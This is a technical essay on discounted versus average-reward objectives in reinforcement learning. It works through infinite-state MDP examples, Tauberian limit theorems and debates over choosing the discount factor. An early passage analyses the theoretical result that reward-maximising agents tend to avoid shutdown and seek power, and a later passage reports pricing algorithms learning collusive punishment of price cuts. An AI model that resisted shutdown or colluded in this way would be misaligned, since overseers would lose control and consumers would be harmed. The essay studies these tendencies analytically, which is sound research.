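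Very few environments meet this condition at every state. Any state reachable in two steps must either also be reachable in one or be equally close after every possible first move, so the agent's choice can never bring a distant reward nearer. The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. If every state can lead to every other and to itself, no state-based reward function makes the optimal choice change with γ. But if entering a new state gives a reward of −1 and each later step there gives 0.5, while remaining in the original state gives 0, the agent should enter only when γ is above 2/3.

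Later versions of the paper use average reward for their broadest claims about power, which Turner and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Under this objective, only the long-run state distributions that the agent can reach matter. Turner and colleagues prove that when several final states are available, it is optimal for most reward functions to avoid ending up in any given one. They conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown if it is a final state and the agent can reach others by avoiding it. The time taken to reach those other states does not affect the average reward. Suppose an agent can shut down on the next step, or walk through a million intermediate states to a choice of 1,000 other final states, and every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown maximises the average reward in 1 case out of 1,001. At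 γ = 0.999 it is optimal in about half of all cases, because the agent is in effect comparing the shutdown reward with the average reward along the first part of the walk. The share approaches 1 in 1,001 only when γ is so close to 1 that the effective horizon is much longer than the walk. Turner and colleagues prove their result for average reward and only conjecture that optimal policies tend to seek power when γ is close to 1.

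## Infinitely many states: endless postponement and limits that disagree

Every threshold so far is for a finite MDP. With infinitely many states, an agent can face an endless series of finite delays, each worth accepting, and earn nothing because it accepts them all.

### A wait that is always worth one more step

The standard example has states 1, 2, 3, …, and the agent starts in state 1. In state n, the agent can either wait, which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to state n + 1, or settle, which gives a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step from then on.

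Settling in state n has a gain of 1 − 1/n. One more wait loses 1 − 1/n once and raises every later reward by 1/(n(n+1)), so it makes up for itself after n² − 1 steps. It is a one-off delay followed by a permanent improvement, and an agent that maximises the gain should accept it. But the same holds in state n + 1 and in every later state, and an agent that always waits has a gain of 0. The supremum of the attainable gains is 1, and no policy attains it. (Settling in a state picked at random only gives an average of numbers below 1.)

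The earlier proof that a one-off delay leaves the gain unchanged covers any finite number of these waits, but not all of them together.

In this example, following the optimality equations leads to waiting forever, which is the worst policy. The gain equation has the solution g = 1 in every unsettled state, and only waiting attains its maximum. The relative-value equation then becomes 1 + h(n) = h(n + 1), so h rises by 1 with every wait. Over T steps, a policy that attains the maximum in both equations collects gT, plus the relative value of its first state, minus that of its last. In a finite MDP, h is bounded, so the relative values are negligible beside gT when T is large. Here, h rises by T over T steps, which cancels gT and leaves a total reward of zero.

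*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a similar example under the motto that immortal agents are lazy. The agent receives a single reward of (k−1)/k for first acting at step k, as in Lattimore and Hutter's example of an inconsistent agent. An agent with a lifetime of m steps should act at step m, so the best plan approaches never acting as m grows. Every policy in Hutter's example has a gain of 0 because the reward comes only once, so the loss from never acting shows up only in the total reward. In the settling example, an agent with a lifetime of T steps does best to settle in the state nearest √(T+1), which is state 10 for 99 steps and state 100 for 9,999.

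### The discounted version

From state 1, settling in state n has the discounted value γ^(n−1) × (1 − 1/n)/(1−γ). Going on to state n + 1 instead multiplies this by γn²/(n² − 1), so one more wait is better exactly when

> n < 1/√(1−γ)

The best state to settle in is therefore about the square root of the effective horizon.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Best state to settle in | Normalised value |
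|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 |

Every discounted-optimal policy eventually settles. But as γ increases, the optimal action in each state n changes from settling to waiting at γ = 1 − 1/n² and never changes back. The optimal policies therefore converge, state by state, to the policy that waits forever as γ approaches 1. Their normalised values converge to 1, but the policy that waits forever has value 0.

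No Blackwell-optimal policy exists, because settling in state n is worse than settling in state n + 1 at every γ above 1 − 1/n². The proof of Blackwell's theorem fails here because policies tie at discount factors of 0.75, 0.889, 0.938 and so on, with no largest one. If a small loss is acceptable, a single policy can still work for every γ close enough to 1. For example, settling in state 1,000 comes within 0.002 of the best normalised value for all such γ.

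### When the agent can move on again

Suppose that settling is reversible. In state n the agent can stay, for a reward of 1 − 1/n per step, or move to state n + 1, for a reward of 0. It can now stay for n steps in each state n before moving on. By the time it leaves state N, it has collected a total reward of N(N−1)/2 in N(N+3)/2 steps. Its average reward is therefore (N−1)/(N+3), which is 0.961 for N = 100 and approaches 1 as N grows.

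No deterministic stationary policy has a gain of 1, because such a policy either stops in some state n, with a gain of 1 − 1/n, or never stops and has a gain of 0. A randomised stationary policy under which the agent leaves state n with probability 1/n at each step does have a gain of 1, because the agent spends n steps in state n on average and so moves less and less often.

A discounting agent does not use the new freedom. At γ = 0.99 it still goes to state 10 or 11 and stays there forever, so there is again no Blackwell-optimal policy.

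### Criteria that no longer agree

Several optimality criteria for undiscounted problems coincide, or nearly coincide, in finite MDPs. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, examined three of them in models with countably many states. Blackwell's criterion maximises the discounted value as γ approaches 1, Veinott's averages the running totals of reward, as in average-overtaking optimality, and Derman's maximises the long-run average reward. Flynn showed that Blackwell's and Veinott's criteria, which are equivalent in finite MDPs, can disagree in these models, and that a policy optimal under either one need not have the best long-run average.

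The stream of doubling blocks from the introduction (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …), whose running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, is enough to see how. In a countable MDP each step of the stream can have its own state, so a stationary policy can produce it. Its normalised discounted value is 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + …, which also never converges but stays between about 0.497 and 0.503 once γ is near 1. Averaging the running totals, as Veinott's approach does, amounts to crediting the stream with a rate per step that swings between 4/9 and 5/9. Now let the agent choose once between the blocks and a steady reward:

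| Steady reward | Blackwell's approach | Veinott's approach | Lower limit of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Blocks | Blocks | Steady |
| 0.47 | Blocks | Neither | Steady |

Flynn also gives fairly weak conditions under which Blackwell's and Veinott's criteria guarantee the best long-run average, and somewhat stronger ones under which the two are equivalent.

### Two limits for one problem

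Even the best attainable values can have different limits. Lehrer and Sorin's *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992) compares the best average over T steps, as T grows, with the best normalised discounted value, as γ approaches 1. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, describes an example that Lehrer and Sorin found, with countably many states, finitely many actions and deterministic moves. Both limits exist in this example, but they differ from each other and from the best long-run average.

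A small change to the waiting example produces the same effect. The agent waits as before, but stopping after n waits now gives a reward of 1 per step for n steps and 0 forever after.

- Over T steps, the agent should wait for half the time and collect 1 for the other half, so the best average is 1/2.
- With discounting, stopping after n waits has the normalised value γ^n × (1 − γ^n). This is largest when γ^n = 1/2, after about 69 waits at γ = 0.99, and the largest value is 1/4.
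- Every policy has a gain of 0, because none collects rewards for more than a finite time.

A single bounded stream of rewards cannot behave like this. Hardy and Littlewood proved in 1914 that if either its running average or its normalised discounted value converges, both do, and to the same limit. One direction is easy to see. The normalised discounted value is a weighted average of all the running averages, in which the average over the first T steps has the weight

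> (1−γ)² × T × γ^(T−1)

These weights are largest near T = 1/(1−γ), so as γ approaches 1 they shift to later running averages. The discounted values must therefore end up inside the range over which the running averages swing, as the doubling blocks illustrate. The converse is harder to prove and depends on the rewards being bounded. Theorems that link two ways of averaging in this way are called Tauberian theorems.

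When the agent has choices, it can pick a different stream for each T and each γ, so the theorem for single streams no longer shows whether the limits agree. Lehrer and Sorin proved that if either the best T-step averages or the best discounted values converge uniformly, then so do the others, and the limits agree. Convergence is uniform if the largest error over all starting states goes to 0.

*A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) extends the theorem to continuous time, and its proof, adapted from Lehrer and Sorin's, shows why uniformity matters. If a policy that is nearly optimal over T steps had an average well below the limit over some early part of the run, its average over the rest would have to be well above the limit. But the limit from the state reached at that point cannot be higher than the limit from the start, since the agent could always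 travel there first, and by uniform convergence the best average attainable over the remaining steps is close to that state's limit. So the policy must do nearly as well over most shorter horizons too, and hence under discounting. This argument fails in the example with n waits and n rewards. An agent that has already waited T steps can stop and earn 1 on each of the next T steps, although the limit from its state is 1/2, so for every T there is a state whose best T-step average differs from its limit by 1/2.

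Oliu Barton and Vigeral believe that two results in a 1998 paper by Arisawa are wrong because they assume only that the values converge from each state separately, not uniformly across states.

### Agreement on values without a policy to match

Uniform convergence does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In the settling example, both families of values converge uniformly, with limit 1 in every unsettled state, but no policy attains 1. In this example, there are still policies whose values are arbitrarily close to 1.

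Monderer and Sorin, in *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming*, constructed a problem in which the values converge uniformly and the limit at the start is 1, yet every policy, randomised or not, has a long-run average whose lower limit is 0. The agent moves through branches of different lengths. A branch of length n starts with about √n steps without reward, then gives a reward of nearly 1 per step until its end, and gives nothing afterwards unless the agent begins a new branch. Each new branch permanently lowers later rewards by a small amount, which is smaller for longer branches. To keep its total loss below 1, the agent has to choose branches whose lengths grow very fast. The unrewarded start of a new branch is short compared with that branch but can be enormous compared with everything before it, so the running average repeatedly falls towards 0. The T-step values are high because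 the agent can pick one branch that suits any fixed horizon.

*General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2013) summarises a sufficient condition that Mertens and Neyman found in the early 1980s. If the discounted values converge uniformly and their total movement as γ rises to 1 is bounded, then for every margin the agent has a policy whose average reward stays within that margin of the limit over all long enough horizons. When such a policy exists, the choice between averaging and discounting matters little. *One simple remark concerning the uniform value* (Khlopin, 2018) proves that if the values converge uniformly, a policy that is uniformly optimal under one of the two objectives is uniformly optimal under the other. This holds for a wide class of games as well as for single agents. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games*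 (2015) also proves a more general theorem that includes Lehrer and Sorin's as a special case.

Renault asks the same question about arbitrary weights on the steps. He measures the impatience of a set of weights by adding up the sizes of the changes from each step to the next. This sum is 1/T for the plain average over T steps and 1−γ for normalised discounting. As impatience goes to 0, the best values have only one possible uniform limit, whatever the shape of the weights. Making each weight small is not enough to guarantee this. If the rewards alternate between 0 and 1, an average over every other step is either 0 or 1, depending on which steps it includes, however many there are.

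### Conditions that restore the finite-state picture

Sheldon Ross gave a widely used condition in 1968, which requires that the expected time to reach one particular state be at most K from every state and under every stationary policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal discounted value of any other state then differs from that state's value by at most K, at any γ. An agent starting elsewhere collects at most K in expectation on the way there. Arriving late reduces the value collected from that state onward by at most a fraction (1−γ)K, and since that value is at most 1/(1−γ), the reduction is also at most K.

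Because these differences stay bounded, they converge to a relative value h along some sequence of discount factors approaching 1. If each state has finitely many actions, h and the limit of the normalised values together solve the relative-value equation. Since h is bounded, it cannot cancel gT as the relative value did in the waiting example, so a deterministic stationary policy that attains the maximum in every state is gain-optimal.

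Waiting for ever and settling for ever both violate the condition, since neither leads back to a common state. Suppose we change the settling example so that the process returns to state 1 with probability 1% after every step, whether or not the agent has settled. The expected return time is then 100 steps, and by the renewal-reward formula the gain is the expected reward between two returns divided by 100. The process goes t steps without returning with probability 0.99^t, which is the weight that discounting with γ = 0.99 gives to a reward t steps ahead. The gain therefore equals the normalised discounted value in the original example. It is highest, at about 0.822, when the agent settles in state 10 or 11. More generally, Eugene Feinberg and Jefferson Huang have used bounds on the time to reach a fixed state to convert average-reward problems into discounted ones.

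The repaired example also has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which settles in state 10 and is optimal at every γ above about 0.998. Ross's condition does not guarantee that one exists. Suppose that on each visit to a home state, a positive integer n is drawn with probability 1/2^n. The agent then takes either 1 at once or 1 + 1/n a step later, and returns home at the same time in both cases. Every round has the same short length, and always taking the larger reward maximizes the gain. But a discounting agent takes the larger reward only if γ is above n/(n+1), and no γ below 1 is high enough for every n.

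Renault gives conditions under which the best values converge uniformly for all patient weights, without requiring the process to return to any state. The conditions require a measure of distance between states with three properties. For every distance, however small, there must be a finite set of states such that every state is within that distance of one of them. Nearby states must have similar rewards. For any move from one of two nearby states, the agent must have a move from the other that leaves the two no further apart. The example with n waits and n rewards does not meet these conditions. From the state reached after 10 waits, the agent can earn 1 for exactly 10 steps starting at once, but it cannot do the same from any later waiting state, so the waiting states all lie far apart. The conditions still allow irreversible choices, and the limit may depend on the starting state.

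### Partial observation

A finite model can lead to infinitely many states if the agent cannot see the state. In a partially observed MDP, the agent receives only signals, and its belief, a probability for each hidden state, serves as the state. Even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs.

Rosenberg and colleagues' example amounts to a device that starts off. Trying to switch it on gives a reward of 0 and succeeds with probability 1/2. Using it gives 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Once on, it stays on, and the agent observes neither the device's state nor its own rewards. After k tries the device is still off with probability 1/2^k, so trying k times and then using it forever has a gain of 1 − 1/2^k. One more try before using the device always raises the gain, but an agent that keeps trying forever earns nothing.

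The agent's doubt halves with each try, so a discounting agent stops much sooner than in the settling example, after 6 tries at γ = 0.99 and 13 at γ = 0.9999. An agent can also try at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use the device at all other steps. It tries infinitely often but less and less often over time, and its gain is exactly 1. This policy is still not optimal for γ near 1, because whenever a try follows a use, swapping the two would raise the discounted value for γ close enough to 1.

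Rosenberg and colleagues prove that with finitely many hidden states, actions and signals, the T-step and discounted limits exist and agree. They also prove that for every margin, there is one policy that stays within that margin of the optimum for all sufficiently long horizons and all discount factors close enough to 1. Although there are infinitely many beliefs, a small change in the initial belief changes the average reward of any policy only slightly. They use this continuity to obtain uniform convergence, then apply Lehrer and Sorin's theorem to show that the two limits agree. The policy they construct may need both randomness and memory beyond the current belief.

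An exactly optimal policy takes more. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, in *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, give a condition that one can check directly. For finitely many hidden states it has a simple form. Let α be the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities from two states under the same action, so that α = 2 means no overlap. Let δ be the smallest overlap between the signal probabilities of two states, so that δ = 1 means that signals carry no information. If

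> α × (3 − 2δ)/2 < 1

then the optimality equation has a solution, an optimal policy exists, and the best average is the same from every initial belief. If α is below 2/3, any signals will do.

The device narrowly fails this condition. Using it doesn't change whether it is on or off, so α = 2, and with δ = 1 the left side equals 1. The condition excludes every model in which some action leads from two states to entirely different states. This removes the danger of irreversible choices, but it also excludes many harmless models, such as the two rooms with an open door, where "stay" keeps the agent in its current room.

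### Discounting with a horizon that grows

Every limit so far compares agents with different discount factors. Hutter instead fixes the weights on rewards and takes the limit as the time step k increases. The agent's future value at step k, counting from 1, is the weighted average of all rewards from step k on. The weights never increase and have a finite sum, but they need not be geometric.

| Weight of step k | Further steps that carry half the remaining weight |
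|---|---|
| γ^k with γ = 0.99 | 69 at every age |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k |
| 1/(k × ln²k) | about k² |

Hutter proves that for any such weights and any bounded rewards, if the long-run average and the limit of the future value both exist, they are equal. The proof does not require a Markov assumption. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the future value has a limit whenever the average exists. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average exists whenever the future value has a limit.

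A stream that alternates between runs of ones and runs of zeros, with run lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, …, has an average of 1/2. Under geometric discounting, its future value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. With the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)), its future value converges to 1/2. Conversely, the average of the doubling blocks does not converge, but their future value does with the weights in the last row of the table.

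Hutter favours quadratic weights because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. In the reversible version of the settling example, an agent with these weights leaves state n at about step 2n², when the loss from one step of delay has become small enough. It therefore never stops improving, and its average reward approaches 1, whereas a geometric discounter stops for good in one state. If settling is permanent, though, the quadratic discounter settles in state 2 and earns 1/2 per step for ever, less than the 0.9 or so that an agent with γ = 0.99 secures. It has to make its only irreversible choice at step 2, when half of its remaining weight falls on the next two steps.

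## Arguments for choosing one objective over another

In many tasks that run forever, nothing determines the discount factor. The rewards may earn no interest, and the process may have no constant chance of ending. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto conclude in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018 edition) that an agent in such a task should maximise its average reward, at least if the task is too large for exact methods. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), which Sutton co-wrote, argues that the usual discounted formulation doesn't define an optimisation problem at all. Defenders of discounting can reply that some rewards do earn interest, that early losses matter, that discounting makes the mathematics easier, and that it can help when the agent's model has errors.

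### An identity that removes the discount factor

The case against discounting relies on the identity that earlier served to bound a patient agent's loss of gain. For a stationary policy with a single recurrent class and a gain of g, weight each state by the long-run fraction of steps that the policy spends in it. If we draw the starting state with these weights, the expected reward is g at every step, so

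> average discounted value = g/(1−γ)

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this result to a 1994 paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the averaged discounted value ranks policies by their gain at any γ, even γ = 0. Naik and colleagues point out that the same argument works for any fixed weights on future rewards, as long as the weights have a finite sum. It doesn't work for hyperbolic weights, whose sum is infinite.

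Their example is an agent that chooses between two loops. The left loop pays 1 at once, and the right loop pays 2 after five steps. If both loops take five steps, the values at γ = 0.5 are:

| Loop | Discounted value where the agent chooses | Discounted value averaged over the loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises discounted value from its current state goes left unless γ is above about 0.84. The averages are higher for the right loop at every γ, because they include the later states of that loop, where the reward of 2 is close. Naik and colleagues therefore warn that standard algorithms such as Q-learning do not maximise the average reward, because these algorithms compare actions from the current state.

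When the delay occurs only once, averaging removes its effect completely. Far spends a long-run fraction of 0 in its waiting states, so those states get zero weight and its averaged value is 1.1/(1−γ) for every finite d. The discount factor therefore does not affect the ranking.

### Which states should count

The main dispute is whether those weights are the right ones. In the standard discounted problem, an optimal policy has the highest value from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. In a large problem, the agent has to use a compact formula, such as a neural network, that cannot represent every policy, so there may be no available policy that is best from every state.

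For example, suppose an agent can't tell rooms X and Y apart, so it must use the same action in both. Action a gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action b gives 0 in X and 1 in Y. Whatever the agent does, the next room is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4.

| Policy | Value from X at γ = 0.5 | Value from Y at γ = 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always b | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

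Neither policy is better from both rooms, so the discounted criterion doesn't rank them, but the gain does. Naik and colleagues mean this lack of a ranking when they say that discounting is not an optimisation problem.

Defenders of discounting can reply that it becomes well defined once we fix a distribution over starting states, because each policy then has a single score, its expected discounted value from the start. If X and Y are equally likely starting rooms, policy a scores 1.1 and policy b scores 0.9. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, use this objective.

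Naik and colleagues reject this objective. They argue that it gives undue weight to the early part of an agent's life, and that the agent may never see its starting states again. They accept that other weightings could be useful in some applications, but regard them as an extension of the usual problem. Their arguments are reasons to care less about the start, but they don't show that a discounted objective with a fixed start is ill-defined, so the paper's title is too strong. In Near and Far, the agent makes its only choice in a state that it never revisits, so giving that state no weight amounts to assuming that the wait doesn't matter.

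Fixing the start has a drawback, because the best available policy may depend on which start is chosen. If the process always starts in Y, b beats a by 1.4 to 0.6. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls this sensitivity undesirable in continuing tasks. The gain avoids this sensitivity only if each policy's gain is the same from every state. If a wall separated X from Y, a would have a gain of 1 from X and 0 from Y, and b the reverse. The average-reward objective would then need a starting distribution too.

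The ranking also stops depending on the starting room when γ is high enough. In the open version of the example, a is better from both rooms at any γ above 5/6. More generally, if there are finitely many available policies and each has a single recurrent class, any two with different gains rank the same way from every state once γ is close enough to 1. The objection is therefore strongest against moderate discount factors, though Naik and colleagues add that many learning algorithms become unstable when γ is very high.

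### Choosing γ by habit

A discount factor close to 1 per step can still imply extreme impatience over a year. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that γ = 0.99 per half hour implies a yearly factor of about 10^−77. A firm facing an interest rate of 5% a year would need γ ≈ 0.999997 per half hour. Although that firm discounts, maximising average profit matches its interests much more closely than maximising discounted profit with γ = 0.99.

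If γ is too low, an agent can also avoid a goal it could reach. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a line of positions from 0 to 5 with a goal at 5. The five moves from 0 to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, pushing forever has a discounted cost of 10 and going to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.4, so the agent keeps pushing. It goes to the goal only if γ is above about 0.916. The long-run average cost is 1 for pushing and 0 for reaching the goal.

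Dewanto and Gallagher observe that experimenters usually judge a trained agent by its undiscounted total reward over runs of a fixed length, which is closer to the gain than to the discounted sum. This practice supports choosing the gain as the objective only if the runs are long enough. Over 1,000 steps, Far with a wait of 100 steps earns 990 and Near earns 1,000, so Near would score higher on the usual test despite its lower gain.

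Dewanto and Gallagher also propose using the gain for tasks that end, such as games. The usual model sends the agent to a final state with no reward, which gives every policy a gain of 0. They replace that state with a reset that starts the next episode, so any delay within an episode recurs and lowers the gain. But this changes the objective from reward per episode to reward per step. An episode that earns 12 in 13 steps has a higher total reward than one that earns 10 in 10 steps, but if the reset takes one step, the shorter episode has the higher gain (0.909 versus 0.857).

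Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found a similar effect in simulated robots. They trained the same algorithms either to count rewards only up to the next fall or to count later rewards too, with a penalty of 10 per fall. With soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, a humanoid robot trained on the first version earned 6.16 per step and fell 1.4 times in 10,000 steps. When trained on the second, it earned 8.01 per step and fell 163.5 times. If the penalty for falling is small and the robot can start again, a fast gait that often leads to falls can have the higher reward rate.

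### The case for discounting

If rewards earn interest or the process has a constant chance of ending, γ is part of the problem's definition, and maximising the gain would solve a different problem. Maximising the gain is also the wrong objective if start-up losses matter, because the gain ignores them. For example, a business that would run out of money while waiting for Far should take the wait into account.

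Discounted problems are also easier to analyse. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the discounted theory works the same way however an MDP's states connect, while average-reward methods often require the user to know or assume how they connect. Discounting also guarantees that ordinary value iteration converges, which may not happen without it.

Recent work has narrowed this advantage. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) prove in *Revisiting Value Iteration* that if the optimal policy is unique and has a single recurrent class, value iteration converges geometrically under both objectives. They measure the error by its span, which ignores a constant added to every value. The guaranteed rate is a factor of ι^(1/n²) per round, where n is the number of states and ι is a constant below 1 that depends on the MDP. This factor stays below 1 as γ approaches 1, but convergence can be slow. With 50 states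 and ι = 1/2, cutting the error to a thousandth could take about 25,000 rounds.

*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies policy mirror descent, which repeatedly shifts a policy towards actions with better estimated values while penalising large changes. In discounted problems, researchers can choose a starting distribution that covers every state, which guarantees that the policy keeps visiting each one. This technique isn't available for average reward, because the long-run average does not depend on the start. Letting γ approach 1 in the discounted results isn't enough either, because many of those bounds grow faster than the effective horizon and become infinite.

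Arda and Eryilmaz instead analyse the average-reward problem directly. For S states, A actions and a mixing time t, the number of samples they need scales with S × t³ + S × A × t², compared with S × A × t³ in the best previous result. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a mixing time of 100, that is about a ninefold reduction, ignoring other factors. They assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, so there are no transient states and therefore no one-off delays to consider.

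The theory of discounted problems is still more mature than that of average-reward problems. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph mainly on discounted and fixed-length problems, reports significant progress on average reward but says that many fundamental statistical questions remain open.

### A lower discount factor as protection against model error

An agent with a long horizon can still do better by planning with a shorter one. If it has estimated the transition probabilities from limited data, a high γ makes its plans depend heavily on small errors in those estimates (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*).

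A small example shows the size of the effect. Action A gives an immediate reward of 1, and action B gives none. Each action then leads with probability 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The expected discounted return of A is therefore higher by exactly 1 at any γ. The agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the two probabilities from 100 trials of each action.

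| γ used for planning | Extra successes that make B look better | Chance of wrongly choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | about 42% |
| 0.9 | 12 | about 5% |

Reaching the good state adds 99 to the discounted value at γ = 0.99, but only 9 at γ = 0.9. With the higher discount factor, two lucky trials are therefore enough to outweigh the immediate reward of 1. The lower discount factor works like regularisation in statistics, which accepts some systematic error to reduce sensitivity to noise.

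The systematic error can lead the agent to choose the worse action. If B's true probability of success were 0.52, B would be better at γ = 0.99, but an agent planning at γ = 0.9 would still choose A, even if it knew the probabilities exactly.

Jiang and colleagues make this trade-off precise for known rewards and estimated transitions. They count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate rewards matter, so there is one such policy, apart from ties. The count never falls as γ rises, and a larger count gives the agent more ways to fit the noise in its data. In their bound, the part of the loss due to estimation error grows with the square of the effective horizon and with the logarithm of this count, and falls with more data.

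The other part of the loss comes from planning with the wrong γ. Dewanto and Gallagher quote a bound on this loss from a 2008 paper by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer. It simplifies to the largest possible reward multiplied by the difference between the two effective horizons. In the worst case, planning at 0.99 when the true discount factor is 0.999 could therefore lose up to 900 times the largest reward, out of a possible total of 1,000 times. In experiments on randomly generated MDPs, Jiang and colleagues found that the best planning discount factor was below the true one when data were scarce, and rose as the agent obtained more data.

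This argument supports discounting as a method. It doesn't imply that later rewards are worth less, and an agent whose real objective is the gain can also use discounting.

### What the axioms assume about early rewards

Another approach is to derive the objective from principles that any reasonable preference should satisfy. Tjalling Koopmans did this for endless streams of consumption in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). The geometric weights come from his stationarity axiom. Under this axiom, if two streams begin with the same first step, deleting that step and moving everything else one step earlier must not change which stream is better.

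Koopmans also uses independence axioms, which allow the value of a stream to be written as a weighted sum of the values of its steps. Stationarity then requires the weights from step 1 on to rank streams in the same way as the weights from step 0 on. Each weight must therefore be the same multiple, γ, of the one before, which gives the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Continuity requires γ to be less than 1.

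The average reward also satisfies stationarity, since deleting one step leaves an average unchanged. It satisfies continuity because if corresponding rewards in two streams never differ by more than ε, neither do the averages. Koopmans's axioms exclude the average reward because it violates sensitivity, which requires that some change to the first step alone make a stream better or worse. No such change affects the average reward. Someone who believes that finite delays should never matter will reject this axiom. The derivation therefore can't settle the dispute, because it assumes part of the answer.

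Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the standard axioms for choice under risk and add one that they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible histories, and let t be an extra first step. The agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

> "t, then A" with probability 1/(1+γ), and B with probability γ/(1+γ)
>
> "t, then B" with probability 1/(1+γ), and A with probability γ/(1+γ)

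Setting the expected utilities equal shows that putting t in front of both histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. So the utility of "t, then A" is a reward for t plus γ times the utility of A. In the most general version, which Pitis derives, γ can vary with the step.

This axiom allows γ = 1, which Koopmans's axioms do not. When γ = 1, the utility of a finite history is the sum of its rewards. If the agent prefers whichever policy has the higher expected total at all sufficiently long horizons, it always prefers a policy with a higher gain, and no one-off delay can change that. The agent still cares about early rewards when gains tie, so its preferences are closer to overtaking optimality than to the gain alone.

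### Combining the two objectives

Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, score a policy by a weighted sum of its discounted and average rewards. If the discounted part is normalised and has weight λ, Near scores 1 and Far scores

> 1.1 × (1 − λ + λγ^d)

Far is then better for every finite delay if λ is at most 1/11, because even losing all of its discounted part would not outweigh its higher gain. If λ is larger, Far is better only up to a maximum delay. At γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.2, that maximum is 605 steps, compared with 95 under discounting alone.

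The compromise loses some convenient properties of both objectives. Krass and colleagues show that randomised stationary policies can beat all deterministic ones, that policies that change over time can do better still, and that an optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose that in a reversible version of Near, the agent earns 1 per step and can leave at any time for Far, with a wait of 100 steps. Let γ = 0.99 and λ = 1/2.

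| Policy | Normalised discounted value | Gain | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.403 | 1.1 | 0.751 |
| Never leave | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Leave with probability 0.0001 at each step | 0.994 | 1.1 | 1.047 |
| Leave after 1,000 steps | 0.99997 | 1.1 | 1.04999 |

Leaving later always raises the discounted part, and any finite departure time gives the full gain. The score therefore approaches 1.05 as departure is delayed but never reaches it, and never leaving gives only 1. The same endless postponement arose earlier, but only with infinitely many states. Krass and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a policy whose score is as close to the best as desired.

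Maximising the gain first and then the bias avoids this problem in finite MDPs. But the bias only breaks ties in gain, so Far is still optimal for any finite wait.

Pricing by competing firms shows why the second step is needed. Frick simulates firms whose algorithms maximise average profit, and finds that in 36% of simulations the firms learn to punish price cuts severely enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable. But a single price cut followed by a few periods of punishment does not change average profit. The loss appears only in the bias, unless the firm keeps cutting its price and is punished each time. Frick treats the strategy with the highest average profit as bias-optimal, but a strategy can maximise average profit without being bias-optimal.

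*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes another way to combine the two objectives. It adjusts discounted values by the average reward and aims for nearly Blackwell-optimal policies. The paper conjectures that ordinary discounting is one reason reinforcement learning had succeeded at games but not at continuing problems in operations research.

### Evidence from learning algorithms

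Anton Schwartz made an early case for learning without discounting in 1993. A discounting learner may choose a mediocre reward nearby over a much better one further away. His alternative, R-learning, estimates the average reward and subtracts it from each reward received. *EVAL* (2025) lists the benefits he claimed, including faster spread of information about rewards and clearer differences between the values of states.

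In *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (2002), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy questioned whether the speed advantage came from the objective. They analysed algorithms that estimate a fixed policy's values as a weighted sum of features. As γ approaches 1, the discounted estimates approach the average-reward ones, apart from a constant. The two algorithms also learn similarly if the constant feature, which has the same value in every state, is suitably scaled. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suggested that earlier experiments favouring average reward may have reflected poor scaling.

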